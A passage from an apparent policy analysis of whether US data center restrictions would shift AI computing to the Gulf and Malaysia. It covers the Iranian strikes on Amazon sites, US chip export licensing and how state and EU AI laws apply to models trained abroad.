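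Gulf capital is easier to document as a motive. OpenAI signed its November agreements in Abu Dhabi while it was asking Emirati state funds for billions of dollars. Bloomberg had reported in October that OpenAI wanted several of these funds, including the AI investor MGX, to anchor a $30 billion funding round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. A developer seeking that money has good reason to keep the UAE's flagship project going. But companies can evidently get Gulf money without building in the Gulf, since MGX also co-led a $30 billion round in February for Anthropic, which isn't a partner in Stargate UAE.

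Regional customers explain some of the demand. ADNOC will run OpenAI's models on infrastructure inside the UAE, and cloud companies prefer sites near busy commercial centers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. Stargate UAE would need much more demand than that to fill its capacity, because all the data centers already in the UAE drew an average of only about 340 MW in 2025. OpenAI says Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centers in the region, told EnterpriseAM that foreign companies are still waiting to see whether Gulf sites can attract enough customers.

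The campus is also a diplomatic bargain in which the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced American chips. The US government benefits partly because the Gulf will run on American technology. Soliman points out that Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply gigawatt-scale sites abroad, which gives Washington a few years to tie the region to American suppliers. Al Otaiba described the arrangement similarly in May, saying that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

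Gulf governments also want AI industries of their own, whatever happens in the US. The UAE appointed an AI minister in 2017 and has since produced models such as Jais and K2 Think, which it offers to countries that can't build their own. Saudi Arabia has moved resources from its NEOM megacity to AI infrastructure, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). Both countries expect oil income to become less reliable. Soliman thinks the Gulf states could take 5% to 10% of the AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade. S&P is much less optimistic and forecasts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia will have less than 2% of new data center capacity by 2030, though the two figures measure different things over different periods.

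A campus built for these reasons could still host displaced American work later. If OpenAI never signs its lease, the first 200 MW could go to a company that a moratorium had blocked at home. That would replace 2% of the 10 GW halted nationally in the earlier examples, and the full 1 GW would replace 10%.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. The attacks caused fires and structural damage and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in the UAE on April 2, which the UAE denied.

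Banking apps, payment companies and business software across the region stopped working. Cloud companies divide each cloud region into zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. This separation protects well against accidents, but the drones damaged two of Amazon's UAE zones at about the same time.

The effects have lasted far longer than a normal outage. By mid-September more than 130 Amazon computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each, according to the Wall Street Journal. That month Amazon said it couldn't recover data held only in one of its UAE zones. In Bahrain, it had run out of ways to recover anything customers hadn't moved before the region went offline. It expects to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

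Amazon helped customers move their data to the US, Europe and elsewhere. The UAE made an exception to its data-residency rules so that some domestic companies could send data abroad while Amazon made repairs. For at least a few months, the war moved computing out of the UAE and back toward the countries that were restricting new data centers.

Iran has since made clear that it regards American data centers as targets. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site had helped supply intelligence to the US military. In late March the Guards listed 18 companies as potential targets, including G42 and several American technology companies. In April the Iranian military threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights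 describes the threat as conditional on American strikes against Iranian power plants.

Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. The fighting eased after April, but there is no peace agreement. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to provide money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

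### Dispersing and hardening the campus

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5 GW campus. Four said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site of 26 square kilometers. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have suitable mountains. The redesign would also include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

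Two of the people said the first phase would go ahead with some added protection against air attack and the changes would mostly affect the rest. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details against security and resilience standards. It didn't deny that the design might change. Both accounts could be accurate, since G42 can keep to its schedule on the first gigawatt while the government reconsiders the other four. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and completion dates.

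Emirati officials have been fairly open about needing better protection. Al Otaiba said in May that the country was reviewing its data centers and energy facilities and would "harden what needs hardening." In November the government's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that designers had to plan for security from the start and protect substations, cable routes and subsea links as well as the buildings (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)).

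Spreading the campus out would make it harder to disable but less useful for training, which works best when the chips sit close together. Inference for customers in the region would be affected much less. Each new site would also need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. The UAE's main advantage has been its ability to plan one large site and its power supply together, which becomes harder with every site it adds.

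### Insurance, costs and the choice of site

Work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the war, according to Gok and other analysts EnterpriseAM interviewed. Some projects are late because equipment is scarce worldwide, and others because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route into the Gulf.

Insurance costs have risen sharply, though no published figure shows by how much. Consultants cited by EnterpriseAM estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, and that advanced security can add up to 5% to construction costs. For a 1 GW building at $9.20 per watt, the upper limit is $460 million. That is about a year and a half of the electricity savings in the earlier example, but less than a fifth of the $2.6 billion difference in construction costs between the UAE and Northern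 Virginia.

A company that only had to pay for guards, nets and jammers would therefore keep most of the savings on construction. Interceptors and underground halls cost much more, but there are no good estimates of how much. It is also unclear how much governments would pay. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the economics of building in the Gulf now looked "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain." Before the war, he had opposed putting American AI data centers there, for other reasons.

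Companies with sites in the Gulf are mostly staying. Microsoft and Amazon have kept their Saudi plans, and strengthening an existing project may be cheaper and faster than starting again elsewhere. New commitments are more doubtful. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." Gok has heard from several international developers that their boards are more cautious about investing further in the Middle East.

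Other countries hope to benefit. In Egypt, Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and the investment firm A15 have committed an initial $400 million to data centers. Gulf governments are considering where to keep backups. Amazon can move a customer's workloads to another continent, but a state that runs banking or public services on its own servers may have nowhere to move them. One possible answer is a "digital embassy," a small data center abroad that remains under the home country's laws. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2019, but no Gulf state has one yet.

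The war made it less likely that American moratoria would drive AI data centers to the Gulf. Amazon's data centers there were on fire four months before New York became the first state to pause permits. A company looking for a new site that summer could still get land, capital and a quick building permit in Abu Dhabi, but it also risked losing $50 billion of buildings and chips to a drone attack. Ohio or Alberta would probably have looked safer to most companies.

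## US export licenses and their conditions

Most chip buyers in the Gulf need an export license from the US government, and since November 2026 many buyers in Malaysia have needed one too. Licenses could in principle keep leakage low, but the 2026 rules are mostly designed to keep American chips away from Chinese companies. They leave the largest American AI companies, which have the most capacity to move, fairly free to build abroad.

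### How a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, so they cover all of Nvidia's leading AI chips since 2022 and the servers that contain them. American rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because chipmakers there use American technology.

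Whether a shipment needs a license depends on its destination, its buyer and how the buyer will use it. Commerce sorts countries into lettered groups, such as A:5 for close allies and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Before November, shipments to about 40 countries needed a license, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). These included Saudi Arabia and Qatar but not Malaysia. Companies headquartered in China need a license wherever they take delivery. Canada, Norway and most of Europe are outside the licensing system unless a restricted company is involved.

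The exporter, usually a chipmaker, server maker or cloud company, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. BIS and other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy, then consider who will use the chips, for what, and how likely the chips are to end up somewhere else. BIS estimates that an application takes about half an hour to submit, but a decision can take much longer. The first approvals for the UAE came nearly five months after its May 2025 agreement with Washington.

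A license usually comes with conditions. The Qatari deal of November 2026 requires controls on physical and remote access and "know your customer" checks, in which the data center establishes who is really renting its machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors compliance. Its January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, caps volume, and requires testing in the United States. Governments seldom publish the full terms of individual licenses, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict they are.

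A buyer that breaks the license conditions risks penalties and may get no more chips. Losing future chips is a strong threat because a data center that can't replace its chips every few years falls behind.

### From worldwide caps to individual deals

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else, including the Gulf states and Malaysia, faced national caps. Trusted companies could buy outside the caps in return for security commitments.

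Those commitments would have directly limited relocation. A large American cloud company using the trusted-company route would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States, and could have put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, such as the UAE. To run 1 GW there, it would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It has not replaced the rule's limit on the share of computing that American companies can put abroad.

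Washington negotiated with one country at a time. Under the May 2025 framework with the UAE, it planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). An earlier plan was for about 100,000 a year. Some American officials thought the US got too little in return for the increase, especially on the UAE's ties to China.

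The first licenses, issued that October, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but none for G42. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, according to Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). A year later Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028.

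Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips fill a data center of about 100 MW. Humain's later 84 MW program has a similar ratio. Applying these ratios to the other approvals gives rough capacities:

| Approval or plan | Maximum chips | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | 500,000 a year | 1.5 GW a year |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 100 MW |
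| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 100 MW |
| Qatar, November 2026 | 300,000 through 2028 | 0.9 GW |

Newer chips tend to draw more power each, so the later figures may be too low. All the figures are upper limits, and actual deliveries have been far smaller. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026.

### Who can skip the license in the UAE

In July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE into group A:5, citing its help in the war with Iran. That didn't open the country to every buyer. The text of the rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the license requirement for AI chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

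- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud arm Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

To stay on the list after April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply to remain. Other companies can apply too, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The July list omits Anthropic and Khazna. Khazna is building Stargate UAE, but its omission may not matter if the chips belong to OpenAI, Oracle or G42.

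The rule sets no annual limit on chips for listed companies. Microsoft could respond to a halt in Virginia by ordering a gigawatt of chips for Abu Dhabi without first seeking US government approval. The original framework's limit of 500,000 chips a year would at least have held additions to about 1.5 GW a year.

Just Security criticizes the change because G42 no longer needs licenses and so no longer has to accept their conditions, including limits on Chinese companies' remote access. This was a reasonable concern in July, but approved companies must still follow separate rules on how they use their chips, and in November BIS added one on remote access by Chinese companies.

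The UAE's new status may not last, a risk that developers have to allow for when planning a campus to operate for 20 years. Just Security notes that the 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. According to its analysis, political scrutiny is likely to continue, and the July decision is vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

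### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Under the Qatari deal, up to 100,000 chips will go to the state company Qai and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar "operated by U.S. companies," according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI, short for Super Intelligence, is the US government's new official term for AI.) The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes those data centers as owned by American companies, but the official wording seems to let a Qatari fund own a building that an American company runs.

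The American share is about 600 MW. If companies used all of it for capacity displaced by a 10 GW halt at home, it would add 6 percentage points to the leakage rate L. But some of it will surely go to work that companies wanted to do in Qatar anyway.

### Matching investment

Under the 2025 framework, the UAE invests a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives. The October licenses followed what a US official described as concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount. When Commerce eased its rules in July, the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

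In 2026 the administration also drafted a rule that would have tied very large chip exports to any country to investment in the US. The rule Commerce issued in November doesn't list this requirement among its changes, so terms still vary by deal. The announcement on Qatar mentions a broader $1.2 trillion economic partnership that includes direct investment in the US, but no matching requirement.

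Matching investment adds US capacity if it funds data centers that wouldn't otherwise be built. In the earlier example, the equipment for a 1 GW site in the UAE cost $30 billion. A $30 billion match would buy about 0.7 GW in Northern Virginia, where 1 GW costs about $42 billion, including chips. If tenants brought their own chips and the match paid only for buildings, it would cover about 2.5 GW.

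Now suppose that state moratoria prevent 10 GW at home, and companies respond by building 2 GW in the UAE. Without matching, L is 20% and the world is 8 GW short. If the match pays for another 1.4 GW in states that are still open, the net loss at home falls to 8.6 GW. The world is then only 6.6 GW short:

L = 2 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 23%

(1 − 0.23) × 8.6 ≈ 6.6 GW

L rises a little because the home country has lost less computing, not because more computing has moved. An estimate of L alone would leave out most of the effect of matching, so it's better to report the world shortfall too.

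The 1.4 GW is a best case. Money from Abu Dhabi doesn't help a Texas project that is waiting for a grid connection get one sooner. If the project already had investors, the Emirati money replaces theirs. Chips can also be the limit, because a chip shipped to the UAE isn't available for the matching site in the US. Matching adds the most when a developer has power and chips but can't raise the money, which happens, especially to companies spending as fast as OpenAI.

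It is also hard to check whether the investments are new. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the country hadn't divided the total into specific projects, so it could count investments it was going to make anyway.

A national halt on data center construction would remove most of the benefit of matching investment. Emirati money could not fund new American data centers, though it could still go into power plants, chip factories or shares in AI companies. Matching therefore reduces the effect of local restrictions much more than the effect of a national halt.

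### The 25% tariff

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that enter the United States on their way to customers abroad. Chips for American data centers are exempt. Under the January rule on sales to China, chips pass through the US for testing, and the government collects the 25% when they arrive.

The US tariff on AI chips probably has almost no effect on relocation to the Gulf. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government can tax chips only when they enter the US, and a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi never does. The tariff also covers only a narrow range of performance that excludes Blackwell, the chip G42 and Humain are buying. A tariff on all AI equipment bound for foreign data centers would be a serious deterrent. On $30 billion of equipment it would cost $7.5 billion, almost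 three times what a company saves by constructing a 1 GW building in the UAE instead of Northern Virginia.

### Malaysia and rented chips

Until recently, most companies could bring American chips into Malaysia without a license. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Washington suspected that some of the chips were smuggled on to China. It was also concerned that Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in Johor, which American rules didn't clearly forbid.

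Malaysia introduced its own control in July 2025. Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, now needs a permit and must give the government 30 days' notice. The requirement does not apply to chips that stay in Johor, even if a customer in Beijing uses them remotely.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement for advanced chips covers purchases abroad by companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would therefore need a license to buy the chips.

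The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since November 19 and makes two changes that matter for relocation.

The first requirement applies worldwide: an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese or other restricted companies more than 12 million TPP of computing. The threshold equals only about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or roughly 1 MW with servers and cooling. Operators can't avoid the requirement by splitting the work among linked data centers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If a data center won't share information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use.

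The rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to restricted companies above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

The second change extends the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unlike Microsoft, a Malaysian or Singaporean operator buying chips for itself now needs a license.

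The remote-access rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. This could matter a lot in Johor, where ByteDance reportedly leases most of the computing. Recommending TikTok videos might qualify, but training a large language model would not. Nobody outside the company can say how much of its computing goes to each.

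The legal basis for controlling rented computing is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The interim final rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027, and a court could still narrow it.

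Enforcement is hard. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats want records on whether American officials mishandled a chip diversion investigation involving Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Comparing the two disclosures could help detect missing chips, since a data center that had diverted its chips would use less electricity than its imports imply. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tougher chip rules for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate.

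### How much relocation licenses can prevent

Together, these rules give the following picture for ordinary purchases of advanced chips as of early December 2026:

| Host | Large American AI company | Local company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No license for eight listed companies | License, except G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | License |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | License | License | License |
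| Malaysia | No license, but monthly reports | License | License |
| Canada, Norway | No license | No license | License |

If a moratorium stopped Google from building in Virginia, Google could send its chips to the hosts in three of the table's four rows without asking permission. Two of these hosts, Canada and Norway, gain the most in the cost model by Qu and colleagues. For companies like Google, the current licenses hardly lower L outside Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

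The November rule might even raise L for an American halt, because it could free up data center space abroad that already has power. If Chinese tenants in Johor lose access to advanced chips, some data centers there will have power and cooling but no customers. American companies are the easiest replacements because they don't need a license. The amount of space this frees depends on how much of ByteDance's computing is exempt and how many licenses BIS grants.

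Licenses limit smaller American developers and local companies, at least for now. A developer that isn't on the UAE list has to apply for a license, and a long review could erase the advantage of building there. Humain still needs approval for any purchases beyond its 35,000 chips. For companies that don't need a license, the war may matter more. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the US.

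Washington could tighten the system quickly. The November rule took effect on the day of publication, and it lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list. Ending the exemptions for American companies would require another rule but no new technology or institution. The old 7% limit is one model for a rule against relocation. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further and would ban chip exports to countries without similar AI safeguards. A new restriction would have less effect on chips already abroad until they need replacing.

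The US government currently wants to increase exports. The Commerce Department presented the Qatari deal as a way to secure American leadership in AI, and the administration opposes slowing AI down. BIS described the November rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed even about controls aimed at China. An administration that supported a moratorium might use licenses very differently.

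### Would refusal send hosts to Chinese suppliers?

The usual argument against strict licensing is that a country that can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Biden's policy had "forced these countries into China's arms." If he is right, the United States loses sales and influence under a strict policy without reducing the number of data centers in the host country.

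The evidence from the Gulf so far is weak. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, which were a generation old, and had had little success. Even 5,000 would be only 1% of the number of chips the US planned to approve for the UAE in a single year, and each is slower than an American chip. Sacks saw Huawei's approach as a reason to move faster, but some officials in the same administration concluded from the small offer that Huawei had little to sell. The estimate of Huawei's output that Feith cited supports their view.

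Huawei also offered remote access to more advanced systems in China. A host could meet some of its own computing needs this way without importing chips. But it wouldn't need a gigawatt campus to do so, and any computing it rented would come out of China's limited supply.

A host could also try to design its own chips and have TSMC make them, but the November rule makes this harder. Holland & Knight notes that designers from most countries outside the allied groups and Taiwan can't qualify as "authorized," so they need a license for their advanced chips unless BIS has approved them individually. This affects even Israel. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia are also outside those groups.

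The argument is stronger over a longer period. If Huawei's production grows several times over, a country that Washington turned away in 2026 may have a real alternative by 2030 and may not come back to American suppliers. Soliman's case for tying the Gulf to American suppliers while Chinese ones are weak rests on this possibility. It is a serious reason to sell chips to Gulf governments for their own use, but it applies much less to American companies that move there. If Washington denied OpenAI or Microsoft a license for Abu Dhabi, they would look for a site in a country where they could use the chips they already have on order rather than switch to Huawei.

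## Which rules still reach a data center abroad

An export license determines whether American chips may go to a site. Once the chips are running, other laws may apply, depending on where the data center is, who owns it, who operates it, and who trains or runs models on it. Debates about the Gulf often confuse these four facts. People who describe the campus near Abu Dhabi as Emirati usually mean its location or owner, while those who describe it as American usually mean its operator or chips.

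### Location, owner, operator and user

Three arrangements already described in the Gulf and Johor show how the four facts can differ.

| | Amazon's Saudi data centers | Stargate UAE | A Johor site leased to ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Malaysia |
| Owner | Amazon | G42, through Khazna | DayOne, of Singapore |
| Operator | Amazon | OpenAI and Oracle | DayOne, sometimes with Oracle |
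| User | Amazon's customers | OpenAI, if it signs a lease | ByteDance, a Chinese company |

Some American companies build their own data centers abroad. By late 2024, Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to Transformer. In other cases, a company from the host country pays for the site and an American lab rents it. The New Arab's *US UAE multi billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* reports that G42 is funding the whole Abu Dhabi campus. It isn't public who will own the chips there. If G42 owns them, OpenAI couldn't take them with it if it left.

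International law gives a state two main grounds for claiming authority over a data center. The territorial principle allows it to regulate what happens on its own land, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. Saudi Arabia therefore has a territorial claim over Amazon's sites there, while the United States has a nationality claim over Amazon. At Stargate UAE, the land and the owner are Emirati, but the United States has a nationality claim over the operators and the intended tenant.

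In Johor, Malaysia has authority over the site, Singapore over the landlord and China over ByteDance. The US and China both have laws that can force their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. China may therefore have a stronger legal claim over ByteDance's work in Johor than the US does, unless Oracle supplies the service or the chips fall under US export rules.

A government's legal claim over a data center abroad doesn't guarantee control of it. If the US government ordered Amazon to shut down a data center in Saudi Arabia and the Saudi government ordered it to keep running, Amazon would have to disobey one of them. The outcome would depend on which government could punish Amazon more and whether the two governments could agree.

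### A review of 775 projects outside the US

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how often the United States could use the nationality principle in this way. The researchers cataloged 775 built or planned data center projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it found nothing, and checked every entry by hand. They recorded 26 variables for each project, including its owner, operator, cost and chips, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

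Private companies, governments and public-private partnerships owned similar numbers of projects. Operators were much more concentrated once the researchers weighted each project by its investment value, a rough stand-in for computing capacity:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
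| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran relatively few projects, but these tended to be the expensive ones. They had some role, such as owner, funder or supplier, in projects that made up 93% of the AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American-designed GPUs.

The review then combines these results with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. The US could have a legal claim over:

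0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76% of world capacity

Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead gives 80%. If American companies also ran every project whose operator the researchers couldn't identify, the 76% would rise to 93%. The 76% could also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centers and the sample probably misses many of them. Epoch AI's figures for GPU clusters give a similar total, about 81%, if American companies run 56% of the clusters outside the US and China and none in China.

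These figures are rough. The search question was about "sovereign compute projects", so the search may have missed ordinary commercial sites. The review's definition of an operator covers both companies that run the building and companies that sell cloud services from it, and these are often different companies. The data also predates the Gulf deals of 2025 and most of the growth in Johor.

The finding on chips will probably hold the longest. Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the first deployment of its AI chips outside China, announced by Malaysia in May 2025, involved only 3,000 chips.

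### Rules for sites and rules for developers

Most of the measures slowing American construction apply to a building or its power supply. New York's permit pause, Oregon's halt on water permits and the Texas grid operator's hold on new connections therefore have no force in Abu Dhabi. A company that moves there follows Emirati rules on land, water and power instead.

Developer-based rules apply to the company that trains a model or to the model it sells, wherever the computing happens. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even a site with 35,000 H100s would pass that threshold in six weeks if the chips ran at 40% of their full 8-bit speed. The Commerce Department approved that many newer, faster chips each for G42 and Humain.

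The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If OpenAI trained a model entirely in Abu Dhabi, the law would still apply once it offered the model to New Yorkers. The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That total includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid those duties by assigning the training to a small Emirati subsidiary.

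Companies that only host models developed by others aren't frontier developers under New York's act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A data center owner such as Khazna would therefore have no duties under the act for housing OpenAI's chips.

The act is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company, because it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer could argue that the law didn't apply if it trained a model abroad, used it only for its own research there and kept its New York staff away from it. But the law is also meant to monitor internal use, since it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months.

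Illinois uses a similar test. Its law applies if a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, according to a summary of the bill by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. California's law has no such clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission could extend California's reach over a company based there, but it could also make the law easier to challenge, because the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce outside its borders. MultiState thinks New York's narrower wording could help the state's law survive in court.

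The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The strictest duties generally start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it.

| Rule | What triggers it | Model trained in Abu Dhabi but sold in that jurisdiction | Model trained and used only in Abu Dhabi |
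|---|---|---|---|
| New York permit pause | A large data center in New York | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, offering or running a frontier model at least partly in the state | Covered | Covered only if part of the development was in New York |
| Illinois law | The same test, applied to Illinois | Covered | Covered only if part of the development was in Illinois |
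| California law | Developing a frontier model | Covered | Probably covered if the company is in California |
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the EU market | Covered | Mostly not covered |

None of the three state laws limits how much computing a developer may use. They mainly require companies to publish safety plans, describe their models and report serious incidents. California's bill is "very light-touch", according to an official analysis for the State Assembly. These laws still apply to a company that moves its data center to Abu Dhabi, but the state rules that were preventing it from building at home do not.

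### Enforcement abroad

A state doesn't need the UAE's help to enforce these laws against OpenAI or Microsoft, because it can sue them at home, where they have offices, customers and bank accounts. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a site, at $50 billion per gigawatt, but the law also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without an up-to-date disclosure statement. The EU can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order a model off the market.

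These rules reach a developer only if it wants to do business in the jurisdiction that made them. If a Chinese company trains a model in Johor, Malaysia, and sells it only in Asia, New York has no case against it. Even if it did, a Malaysian court would be unlikely to enforce a New York fine, since courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties. Export rules can still reach such a company because it needs American chips.

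Gathering evidence abroad is harder than collecting a fine from an American company. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers how the developer protects its unreleased models, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. A developer can let the auditor into a site it owns, but if the site belongs to G42, the auditor may need G42's permission and a UAE visa.

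### What inspectors can see

Moving a data center abroad affects oversight of the facility much more than testing of the models. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, an outside evaluator needs access to the model, which the developer can provide over the internet from any country. Someone checking how many chips a data center holds, or whether those chips are training an undisclosed model, needs to visit the site or see the operator's records.

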